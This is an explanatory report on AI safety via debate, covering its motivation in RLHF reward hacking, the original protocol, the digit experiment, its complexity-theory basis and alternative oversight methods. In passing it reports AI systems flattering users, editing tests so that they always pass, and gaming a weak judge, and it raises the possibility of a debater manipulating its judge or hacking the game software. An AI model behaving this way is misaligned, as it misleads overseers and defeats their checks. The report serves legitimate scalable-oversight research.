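# AI safety via debate and its protocol variants

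## What problem is debate meant to solve?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who is weaker than either. The judge picks a winner, and both systems learn from the verdict as their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the scheme at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Theorists have since revised its rules several times, and experimenters have tested it with human judges and with language models standing in for them.

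### Training on human judgments

Debate responds to a weakness in how developers train language models, which produce text and computer code. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers use a reward model because human ratings are expensive, and comparisons because people's numerical scores are inconsistent.

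In this report's recurring example, an AI system writes a pull request, a bundle of edits to shared software that a colleague reviews before it enters the main code. The pull request touches forty files, and the reviewer has half an hour. The AI's developer wants code that works but can collect only the reviewer's opinion, and the training algorithm usually uses a prediction of that opinion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats these as three separate rewards (correctness, human rating and proxy), with the weaknesses of the human rating passing into the proxy. Working code raises the predicted opinion, but so does code that looks tidy and passes the two or three tests a hurried reviewer is likely to run. This hardly matters as long as the reviewer can tell a good change from a bad one. Once the reviewer cannot, training rewards the appearance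 of quality, and a model can get more and more reward without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, then gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each output. After training, the evaluators approved more of the outputs, although barely more of them were correct. They also accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. These figures deserve little weight. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, reports faults in the code. It cut the stories so short that in roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer,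 and the reward model never saw the story. When the three researchers repaired these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups, and without human evaluators. They do not dispute that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

An update to one of OpenAI's models provides better evidence for that general claim. On 25 April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, and the company said the changes weakened the main signal, in an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.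 Those clicks came from ordinary users, not from paid evaluators with instructions, so we can't infer from the episode how a careful RLHF process would fare.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because experimenters can know the correct answers and keep them out of the training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition-style problems, with a smaller, weaker Gemini model as the only judge of its solutions. As training continued, the judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined. The experimenters could see the decline only because they knew the correct answers, which they would not have on many real tasks. The judge was a model, not a person, but developers may well adopt a similar arrangement, in which an older model grades its successor's work.

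### Why more reviewers are not the answer

The trend is toward more work for each reviewer, so the reviewer of the forty files can't count on getting more time or more colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of using AI tools to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

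Evidence from public code is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for pull requests with signs of AI use, but weighting by contributor removed the gap. Neither finding proves that the code got worse, and in the company that He and colleagues studied, the rates of reversed changes and later repairs stayed flat. But human attention per change is falling while the changes get larger.

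Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether an overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources than that system does. Some tasks avoid this problem because a computer can check the result, as with a numerical solution or a formal proof, and developers can use that check as the reward. This can still go wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, mention coding systems that learned to edit the tests so that they always pass. Many other tasks have no such check. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system that carries out a social science research project. It could calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and write up whichever was most surprising, and an expert who reads only the finished paper might never know.

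### The idea of debate

Debate gives the overseer a second AI system, which is rewarded for exposing the first one's faults. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pull request. One system, Alice, wrote the code, and another, Bob, reviews it. Bob claims a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice defends the value by tracing the function step by step on that input. Bob then disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program relies on), claiming the library does not behave as Alice said. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without having read the forty files.

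This saves the judge a lot of work, provided that Bob can find the flaw if there is one and that the narrow point on which the debate ends bears on whether the code as a whole is good. Much of the theory of debate is about rules under which both conditions would hold.

Alice and Bob are called debaters, meaning AI systems that earn reward by winning the judge's verdict. The judge may be a person, a weaker model or, in mathematical proofs, an algorithm. The protocol is the set of rules for who says what and when, what the judge sees and how the rewards work. The honest strategy is the way of playing that a protocol prescribes for a debater with the correct answer.

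The word "debate" also has two uses. It can mean a training scheme, as above, in which the debates take place during training. Irving and colleagues note that the finished system can then give its answer without an opponent. The word can also mean a decision aid, in which a person listens to two AI systems argue before making a choice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) concerns this second use, so it compares what judges believed before the debate with what they concluded after it. A good result for one use does not automatically carry over to the other, because training changes how the debaters argue.

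### Games and equilibria

Debate in its standard form is a zero-sum game, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting the other's mistake pass. In the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times on each solution, and if six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. These shares add up to one rather than zero, but the constant doesn't affect how either side should play.

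Developers can train debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. Go and chess programs have reached superhuman strength this way, with an opponent that improves as fast as they do. For debate, Kenton and colleagues had a single model play both Alice and Bob under different instructions.

Since both sides keep changing, it is not obvious where such training ends up. Theorists therefore study equilibria, which are combinations of strategies at which training could settle. The theorems about debate do not all guarantee the same kind of equilibrium.

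A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each pick at random with equal odds are in a Nash equilibrium. Picking at random is not the best reply to every opponent, since paper does better against someone who always plays rock.

A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, however the others bid. A pair of dominant strategies is always a Nash equilibrium, but some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have a Nash equilibrium even though neither player has a dominant strategy.

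In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds as well as possible. A shop that prints its prices for the season, knowing that a rival will read them before setting its own, is a leader. If Alice leads in a debate, a Stackelberg guarantee means that for every dishonest strategy she might use, Bob has some strategy that beats it. But a strategy that beats one dishonest Alice may lose to another, so Bob may have to learn a new one whenever Alice changes hers. If honesty is dominant, Bob can use the same honest strategy against all of them. Li and colleagues therefore consider the Stackelberg guarantee much weaker. They add that training for dominant strategies is more stable in practice, which is plausible, though their paper supports this with an argument rather than training runs.

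### Proof, checking and the judge as oracle

A debate protocol works if it is both complete and sound. Completeness means that a debater with a correct claim can always win. If the pull request is correct, Alice can defend it against anything Bob might say. Soundness means that a debater can always beat an opponent whose claim is false. If the code has a serious bug, Bob can win however cleverly Alice argues. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a judge could approve every pull request to get completeness or reject every one to get soundness.

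The theory also draws on computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the proof takes far longer. For example, fitting several hundred exams into twenty time slots so that no student has two at once may require an enormous search, but a finished timetable is easy to check.

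Irving and colleagues use the two classes as an analogy for supervision. Tasks that people can perform correspond to P, and an AI system can learn them by imitation. Tasks that people can't perform but can recognise when done successfully, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, correspond to NP, and human ratings are enough to supervise them. The forty-file pull request fits neither description, because a reviewer may miss the bug even with Alice's full explanation. Debate is meant to handle such cases, and in theory it lets a weak judge answer questions in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question.

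These theorems represent the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers single questions. For example, given the question "Does the live system run the version of the library that the documentation describes?", it returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The number of questions a protocol puts to the oracle measures how much human effort the protocol needs. This lets theorists prove things about debate without a theory of how people think, but it takes the oracle's answers as the standard of truth, which overstates how reliable human judges are.

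Theorists have used these tools to compare a series of protocols: the original debate game (2018), cross-examination and market-making (both 2020), doubly-efficient debate (2024), prover-estimator debate (2025) and sensitivity-based debate (October 2026).

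## How did the original debate game work, and why was honesty expected to win?

The debate game grew out of a simpler idea, which was to train a second system to explain answers that people can't judge themselves. But the explanation might also be hard to judge, so a third system would have to explain that, and so on with no obvious end. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving recalled that the solution came to him after the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. If the second system looked for flaws in the answer, and the third looked for flaws in the second's criticism, the series would become a zero-sum game, which machine learning was proving very good at.

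Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole debate and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction in ordinary language. *AI safety via debate* gives the example "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The word "useful" keeps a debater from winning with irrelevant truths. It also means that ethics as well as facts can decide a debate about what someone should do.

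Debaters choose their own answers and may both give the same one, unlike in a courtroom, where someone may have to defend the weaker case. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), strong debaters should often tie if honesty is the winning strategy, because a debater who disagrees with a true answer would lose.

A debater that expects its answer to be attacked does best to open with one that will survive. If the training worked, the system can therefore answer without an opponent, and the user can stop after step 2. Irving described two more cautious options to the Future of Life Institute. The system could debate the question against itself a thousand times, judged by a model that predicts human verdicts, to get better evidence about which answer wins. Or the user could judge a few debates themselves and learn the reasons along with the answer.

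### The central claim

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

If it is true, they also hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every Nash equilibrium, that self-play would find something close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the trained debaters would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures. Theory can help with the first hope if it assumes an ideal judge, as the paper's PSPACE theorem does. With human judges, all three hopes are empirical.

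The argument for the central claim is that a false story has to fit every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit. A forum post, *The limits of AI safety via debate*, originally objected that a simple falsehood can be easier to explain than a complicated truth. If accepted physics were fundamentally wrong and both debaters knew it, the dishonest debater could argue in terms the judge already understands, while the honest one would seem to have to teach the judge a new theory. The post's author largely withdrew the objection after an exchange with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. The honest debater can begin by pointing out inconsistencies in the familiar theory and introduce its replacement gradually, which is a good reply as long as the judge keeps listening.

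It also needs an opponent who can find the inconsistency. Irving's example in the interview is a debater who claims there are no black swans when exactly one exists. The refutation is easy to state, but the opponent has to find the one black swan in the world.

### One path through a tree of arguments

The paper illustrates the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins.

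The judge's opinion changed twice in this exchange, so stopping as soon as the judge felt sure would have been a mistake. After the opening answers, the judge had forgotten about the passport, and after Alice's objection, the judge didn't know about the expedited service. The debate should end when one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement would change the judge's mind.

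The debaters never mentioned Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Everything they might have said forms a tree, in which each statement branches into all the possible replies. The full reason for preferring Bali is the whole tree, which is far too large for anyone to read. A single path can still be good evidence, because Alice could have taken any branch and chose the passport as her best chance. If her best objection fails, her weaker ones would presumably have failed too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example of a weaker branch. Alice says Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the user prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. A strong Alice would foresee these replies and avoid that branch.

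The same reasoning applies to Go. One game between two strong players is evidence about who opened better, even though it is only one of the many games they could have played, and a beginner can see who won from the final score. But the evidence is weaker when the players are weaker. If Alice overlooks a decisive objection to Bali, the judge learns little about the rest of the tree from her defeat.

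Even very short debates can be powerful under this assumption. If the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one in the world, because if the first debater named any other place, Bob would win by naming a better one.

A debater who switches to a new argument loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her first answer, Alaska, as she in effect conceded by switching. The rule penalizes a change of mind that we would admire in ordinary discussion, but in training it gives Alice a reason to open with Hawaii next time and spares the judge from following several unfinished arguments at once.

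For the same reason, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving a point unanswered, but requiring an answer to every point here would make the debate cover the whole tree again. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find this unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob.

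The rule also works poorly for conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. I doubt this is enough on its own, because even a well-calibrated debater will be overconfident about some points, and the opponent can choose to attack those.

Some questions will be too hard for any debate of reasonable length. The judge should therefore reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater can defend the admission, because otherwise "nobody can know" would win every debate. For example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets.

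### Narrowing the dispute to something checkable

Suppose the debaters disagree about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep narrowing the dispute until they disagree about a single logical step, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what all its terms mean. If Alice loses on that step, she can't move on to another lemma, because she claimed this one was the first mistake.

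A debate can be short even when the chain of reasoning is long. Alice can state what the argument has established by its midpoint, and Bob can say which half contains the error. They then split that half the same way. After about ten rounds, they have narrowed a chain of a thousand steps to a single step.

The question or the answer may also be too large for the judge to examine in full. Irving and colleagues give the examples of a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky and a hundred-page report on economic policy. In such cases, the debaters reveal only the parts that matter. If Bob has hidden a harmful argument in the middle of a long report, Alice can win by pointing to that passage.

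This only works if the debaters cannot fake what they reveal. Suppose both debaters have seen how a coin landed and the judge has not. If Alice says heads and Bob says tails, no argument can help the judge unless someone uncovers the coin. A debate therefore needs evidence whose authenticity doesn't depend on the debaters' honesty, such as a pixel from the actual image or a passage from the actual document. Many later experiments give debaters verified quotations for this purpose. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debaters who support factual claims with links to scientific papers or with code that the judge can run.

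Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it to a judge who can't see it. The players may say anything and draw rectangles, but each can reveal only one genuine pixel. For example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob lies and says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the dispute narrows towards one pixel. If Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't reveal it to prove her wrong, he has conceded the point. One pixel each can therefore support many claims, even if neither player reveals one.

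In informal play the honest person usually won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns against relying on this. The judge can ask both players to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, and people find it hard to invent consistent details that fast, but an AI system might not. A pixel also shows only a colour, so if the players agree on the colours but disagree about whether a dark patch is a nose or fur, the judge has to know something about cats and dogs.

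### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, then used it as the judge without changing it further. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four.

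Both debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They named their digits, then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had six, or four in the shorter version. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge rated more likely. The pixels were always genuine, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which ones to show. In Irving and colleagues' example, the image is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 6 would also have. Bob answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink.

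The debaters were search programs rather than trained networks. They used Monte Carlo tree search, picking each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would respond to them. To approximate the best possible liar, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and gave the liar the win if any of the nine succeeded.

In another version, without commitment, the liar did not have to name a digit. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the choice was wrong. The table gives the share of images on which the judge chose the correct digit, averaged over who moved first.

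| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment makes a large difference because the honest debater then knows which lie to refute. Without it, the honest debater's three pixels (or two, in the four-pixel game) have to help rule out nine digits at once. The version without commitment is also the fairer comparison with random pixels, since the judge chooses among ten digits in both. There, debate raises accuracy by 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. If the honest debater moves first with four pixels, accuracy is 51.0 per cent, barely better than with random pixels. The version with commitment is closer to the game as proposed, though, because both debaters state their answers before they argue.

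Most of the lies that succeeded claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. The researchers suspect this happened because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink. Otherwise, an honest debater could have shown that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The kinds of evidence a protocol allows can therefore determine which lies succeed.

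The experiment supports the idea that honesty has an advantage when the evidence is genuine and both sides play very well. It doesn't test whether training would produce such play, because nobody trained the debaters. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík later used debate to train a classifier, but that task also involved images. The debaters in the digit game also knew more than the judge but did not reason better, whereas the proposal is meant for debaters that do both. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the results promising but asked whether lying would still be harder when statements are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception. Researchers have since tried debates in text, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge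 Accuracy* (2024) describes the results as mixed.

### Doubts in the original proposal

Irving and colleagues discuss at length how debate could fail, and many of their worries concern the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Panels of judges, training, or tests for selecting good judges might help. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may help good judges reach better conclusions than they could alone but lead biased judges to worse ones. If so, there may be a threshold of ability above which debate works, though the paper describes this threshold as only an intuition, and nobody knows whether people are above it.

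As in RLHF, developers would also need a model to predict the judge's verdicts. The proposal assumes that judging is easier than debating, so this model could be weaker than the debaters. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that if the model had to reach human level first, developers would have to align it before they could use debate to align the debaters. He considered this concern unresolved.

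Statistical questions pose a different problem. To debate the average height of people in the world, Alice and Bob would have to split the population into regions, then into smaller regions, until they reached individuals. Irving instead proposed picking one person at random and penalising Alice by the square of the difference between her claim and that person's height. Her expected penalty is lowest if she states the true average, so a very short game is enough. He had no equally neat solution for someone who has studied years of weather records and simply has a feeling that it will rain tomorrow.

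Training could also go wrong even if honesty is the best strategy. Both debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but not always. Real debaters will also only come close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters would miss some arguments without deliberately misleading the judge, but they concede that this hope "is far from a solid argument". Learning to debate may also take more computation than learning to answer directly, in which case developers might choose direct answering even though it is less safe.

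The paper acknowledges that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest would require a way to measure honesty, which the developers lack. It would also let the debaters earn reward by agreeing on the same lie, so the scheme has to keep them as rivals. A very capable Alice might still manipulate the judge psychologically, or break into the software that runs the game and make both debaters win forever. Short statements would make manipulation harder, and Bob could win by exposing either attempt. This protection fails if Alice's first successful attack already puts her beyond the developers' control.

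## How much can a weak judge decide through debate?

The theory of debate starts from an ideal case in which the judge never makes a mistake and both debaters play perfectly. To find out how hard a question such a debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time (the class P), while the debaters may compute for as long as they like. How hard a question they can settle depends on how many statements they may make.

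### The ladder of statements

If the debaters make no statements, the judge sees only the question q and returns H(q). This solves the problems in P. Supervised learning, which trains a model to copy the judge's answers, may remove the judge's random errors, but it can't go beyond what the judge knows.

If Alice may make one statement, x, she can give the judge something to check, such as a finished exam timetable. The answer to the question, q, is yes if some x would satisfy the judge, H. Logicians write this as ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there is". The judge can decide the problems in NP this way.

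Harder questions need a reply from Bob. Suppose Alice claims that a long function in the pull request could be half the length and still do the same job. She writes a shorter version, x, but the judge can't test both versions on every input. Bob therefore looks for an input, y, on which they give different results, and the judge runs both on it. Alice's claim is true if there is a short version that agrees with the original on every input Bob could pick. In symbols this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for every". Theorists call the class of such problems Σ₂P.

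Further statements keep adding "there is" and "for every" in turn.

| Statements | Formula | What the judge can settle | Corresponding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Games of two moves |
| A fixed number, n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | Games of n moves |
| Polynomial in the length of q | The same, with more moves for longer questions | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

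The order of the moves can decide who wins. In the lecture slides *Computational Complexity*, Goldberg (2022) presents such formulas as a game in which two players take turns setting variables to true or false. Suppose Alice and Bob set one variable each, and Alice wins if exactly one is true. She loses if she moves first, because Bob can copy her choice, but wins if she moves second, because she can pick the opposite of his.

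Nobody has proved that each class on this ladder contains more problems than the one before. Even P and PSPACE could be the same class, although very few theorists expect that.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the top of the ladder with the problem of counting prime numbers. In a small version of the problem, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test all sixteen.

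Alice has to say how many of her seven primes lie between 1 and 8 and how many between 9 and 16. Bob then challenges one of the two halves. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she splits it | True split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13 to 16 |
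| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four challenges, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put her extra prime elsewhere, but she could not have avoided a false claim, because the true counts for the two halves add up to six. If she had said six at the start, she could have given the true count for every half, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

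The judge checks four additions and one number. Doubling the range adds only one challenge, so a hundred challenges are enough for all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, about a 1 followed by thirty zeros.

### The theorem and its proof

For any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a fast judge such that perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues prove this in two lines, relying mostly on a textbook theorem. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a fast algorithm H such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) is true, with polynomially many variables. Alice picks the values that follow each ∃, Bob picks those that follow each ∀, and H judges the result. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

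Halving explains why such a formula exists. Suppose a program's entire state, including its place in the code, fits into 100 bits. The program can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰ different states, so if it ever stops, it stops within that many steps. Otherwise it would return to an earlier state and loop forever. Alice claims that the program ends with "yes". She writes down the program's state at each midpoint, and each challenge halves the disputed stretch as before. Even if the program runs for longer than the age of the universe, a hundred challenges narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check.

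Debate with a fast judge can't decide problems outside PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such game by following one line of play to its end, recording the result, and reusing the same memory for the next line. This may take exponential time, but PSPACE limits only memory.

The mathematics is much older than the 2018 proposal. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) described an imaginary computer that can split into many copies at each step. At an existential step, it accepts if at least one copy accepts, and at a universal step, only if all of them do. Existential steps correspond to Alice's moves and universal steps to Bob's. The paper proved that such a machine solves exactly the PSPACE problems in polynomial time, and connected it with winning strategies in games.

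Complexity theorists were already using the word "debate" in the 1990s. *Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) credits Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor with showing in 1993 that a judge who makes some random choices can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits from a long debate between two players. Irving and colleagues later applied this theory to training AI systems, with a person in place of the algorithm H. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that a judge without randomness also needs to read very little.

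### Why one persuader is not enough

That change matters because an algorithmic judge doesn't strictly need a second debater. In an interactive proof, a fast verifier puts questions, which it can choose at random, to a single prover who may be lying. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that this arrangement can also decide every problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. One untrusted AI system would then be enough, with no need to train Bob.

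Shamir's method turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The resulting polynomial agrees with the logic at 0 and 1 but also has values at other numbers. For example, "x and y" equals 15 when x is 3 and y is 5. The real method uses remainders after division by a large prime. A prover who lies about the whole formula has to lie about most of these extra values, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a test at one random point will almost certainly expose the lie.

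The verifier can calculate the extra values only because it has the formula. Nobody has a formula for human judgment, so theorists treat it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. A reviewer can answer a question when its variables are set to "true" or "false", but not when one is set to 3. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false once the computation can consult such an oracle.

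Suppose the judge must decide whether a reviewer would approve an even number of the million lines in a program. A single false answer about any line reverses the result. If only Alice is talking, the judge has to check all million lines, because she could have lied about any of them. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give essentially this reason why no efficient single-prover method can work for every computation that uses an oracle, a result they credit to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

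With Bob present, the problem becomes easy again. Alice says whether the number of approved lines in each half of the program is odd or even, and Bob challenges a half she got wrong. They repeat this within the challenged half until, after twenty challenges, one line is left, and the judge asks the reviewer about only that line. The proof of the PSPACE theorem works unchanged for any kind of oracle, because H consults the oracle only when checking the final position.

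A result relativises if it stays true no matter which oracle all the parties can consult. Chen and colleagues quote a statement by the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reason is that a protocol for human judges shouldn't depend on human judgment having some convenient mathematical form. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't apply to tasks where a program can check the result, as with formal proofs. It is also only a minimum requirement, because a theorem that holds for every oracle also holds for one that gives foolish answers.

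Not all results about competing provers relativise. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied games in which two provers with unlimited computing power compete before a fast verifier. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits them with much of the theory of such games. Feige and Kilian found ways to decide PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than a single prover needs. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors point out that these shorter protocols don't carry over to a black-box judge because they rely on algebraic methods.

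### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues would still prefer to avoid debate because it needs two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them has to be truthful. Irving and colleagues would reply that the incentives are supposed to produce truthfulness, since Bob gains by exposing Alice. But the theorem guarantees only that the honest side can win. If training produces two debaters who defend the same falsehood, the judge will never hear an argument against it.

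Chen and colleagues' alternative works for robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if more than 1 per cent of the answers behind it are false. The AI system commits to all the answers, and the judge checks 300 at random. If the conclusion is false, the judge will find a false answer about 95 per cent of the time. The difficult part is stopping the system from changing its answers after it learns which ones the judge will check, and most of the paper's mathematics deals with this. Chen and colleagues also have a method for oracles that behave like low-degree polynomials, for which something like Shamir's arithmetic works again.

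Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, found a less demanding way to stop an AI system from adapting its answers. The judge saves a copy of the system's state and restores it before each question, so the system has no memory of earlier questions. They tested this on computations that used the handwritten-digit judge from the 2018 experiment as their oracle. For the largest computation, a direct calculation would have consulted the oracle 67 million times, whereas the protocol's judge typically consulted it about 76 times. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

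How far these methods can replace debate depends on how many important questions are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that human answers contain errors anyway, so a conclusion that depends on every answer being correct isn't worth much. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against human error but doesn't help when the task itself is fragile. One bad line among 10,000 can make a program fail, and a random sample of 300 lines has only a 3 per cent chance of including it. In such cases, the judge needs someone with a reason to look for the bad line.

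### Amplification: answering the whole tree

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, another 2018 proposal, by Christiano and others. Both build on recursive decomposition, which means splitting a question into smaller ones until each is easy enough to answer.

In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, the current AI model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. For example, a person who can add and test whether a single number is prime can help train a model to count the primes up to 16. The model first learns which single numbers are prime, then how many primes there are in each pair of numbers, each group of four, each group of eight, and finally all 16. The person never does more than one addition per question. To save human effort,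 developers would also train models to choose the subquestions and combine the answers.

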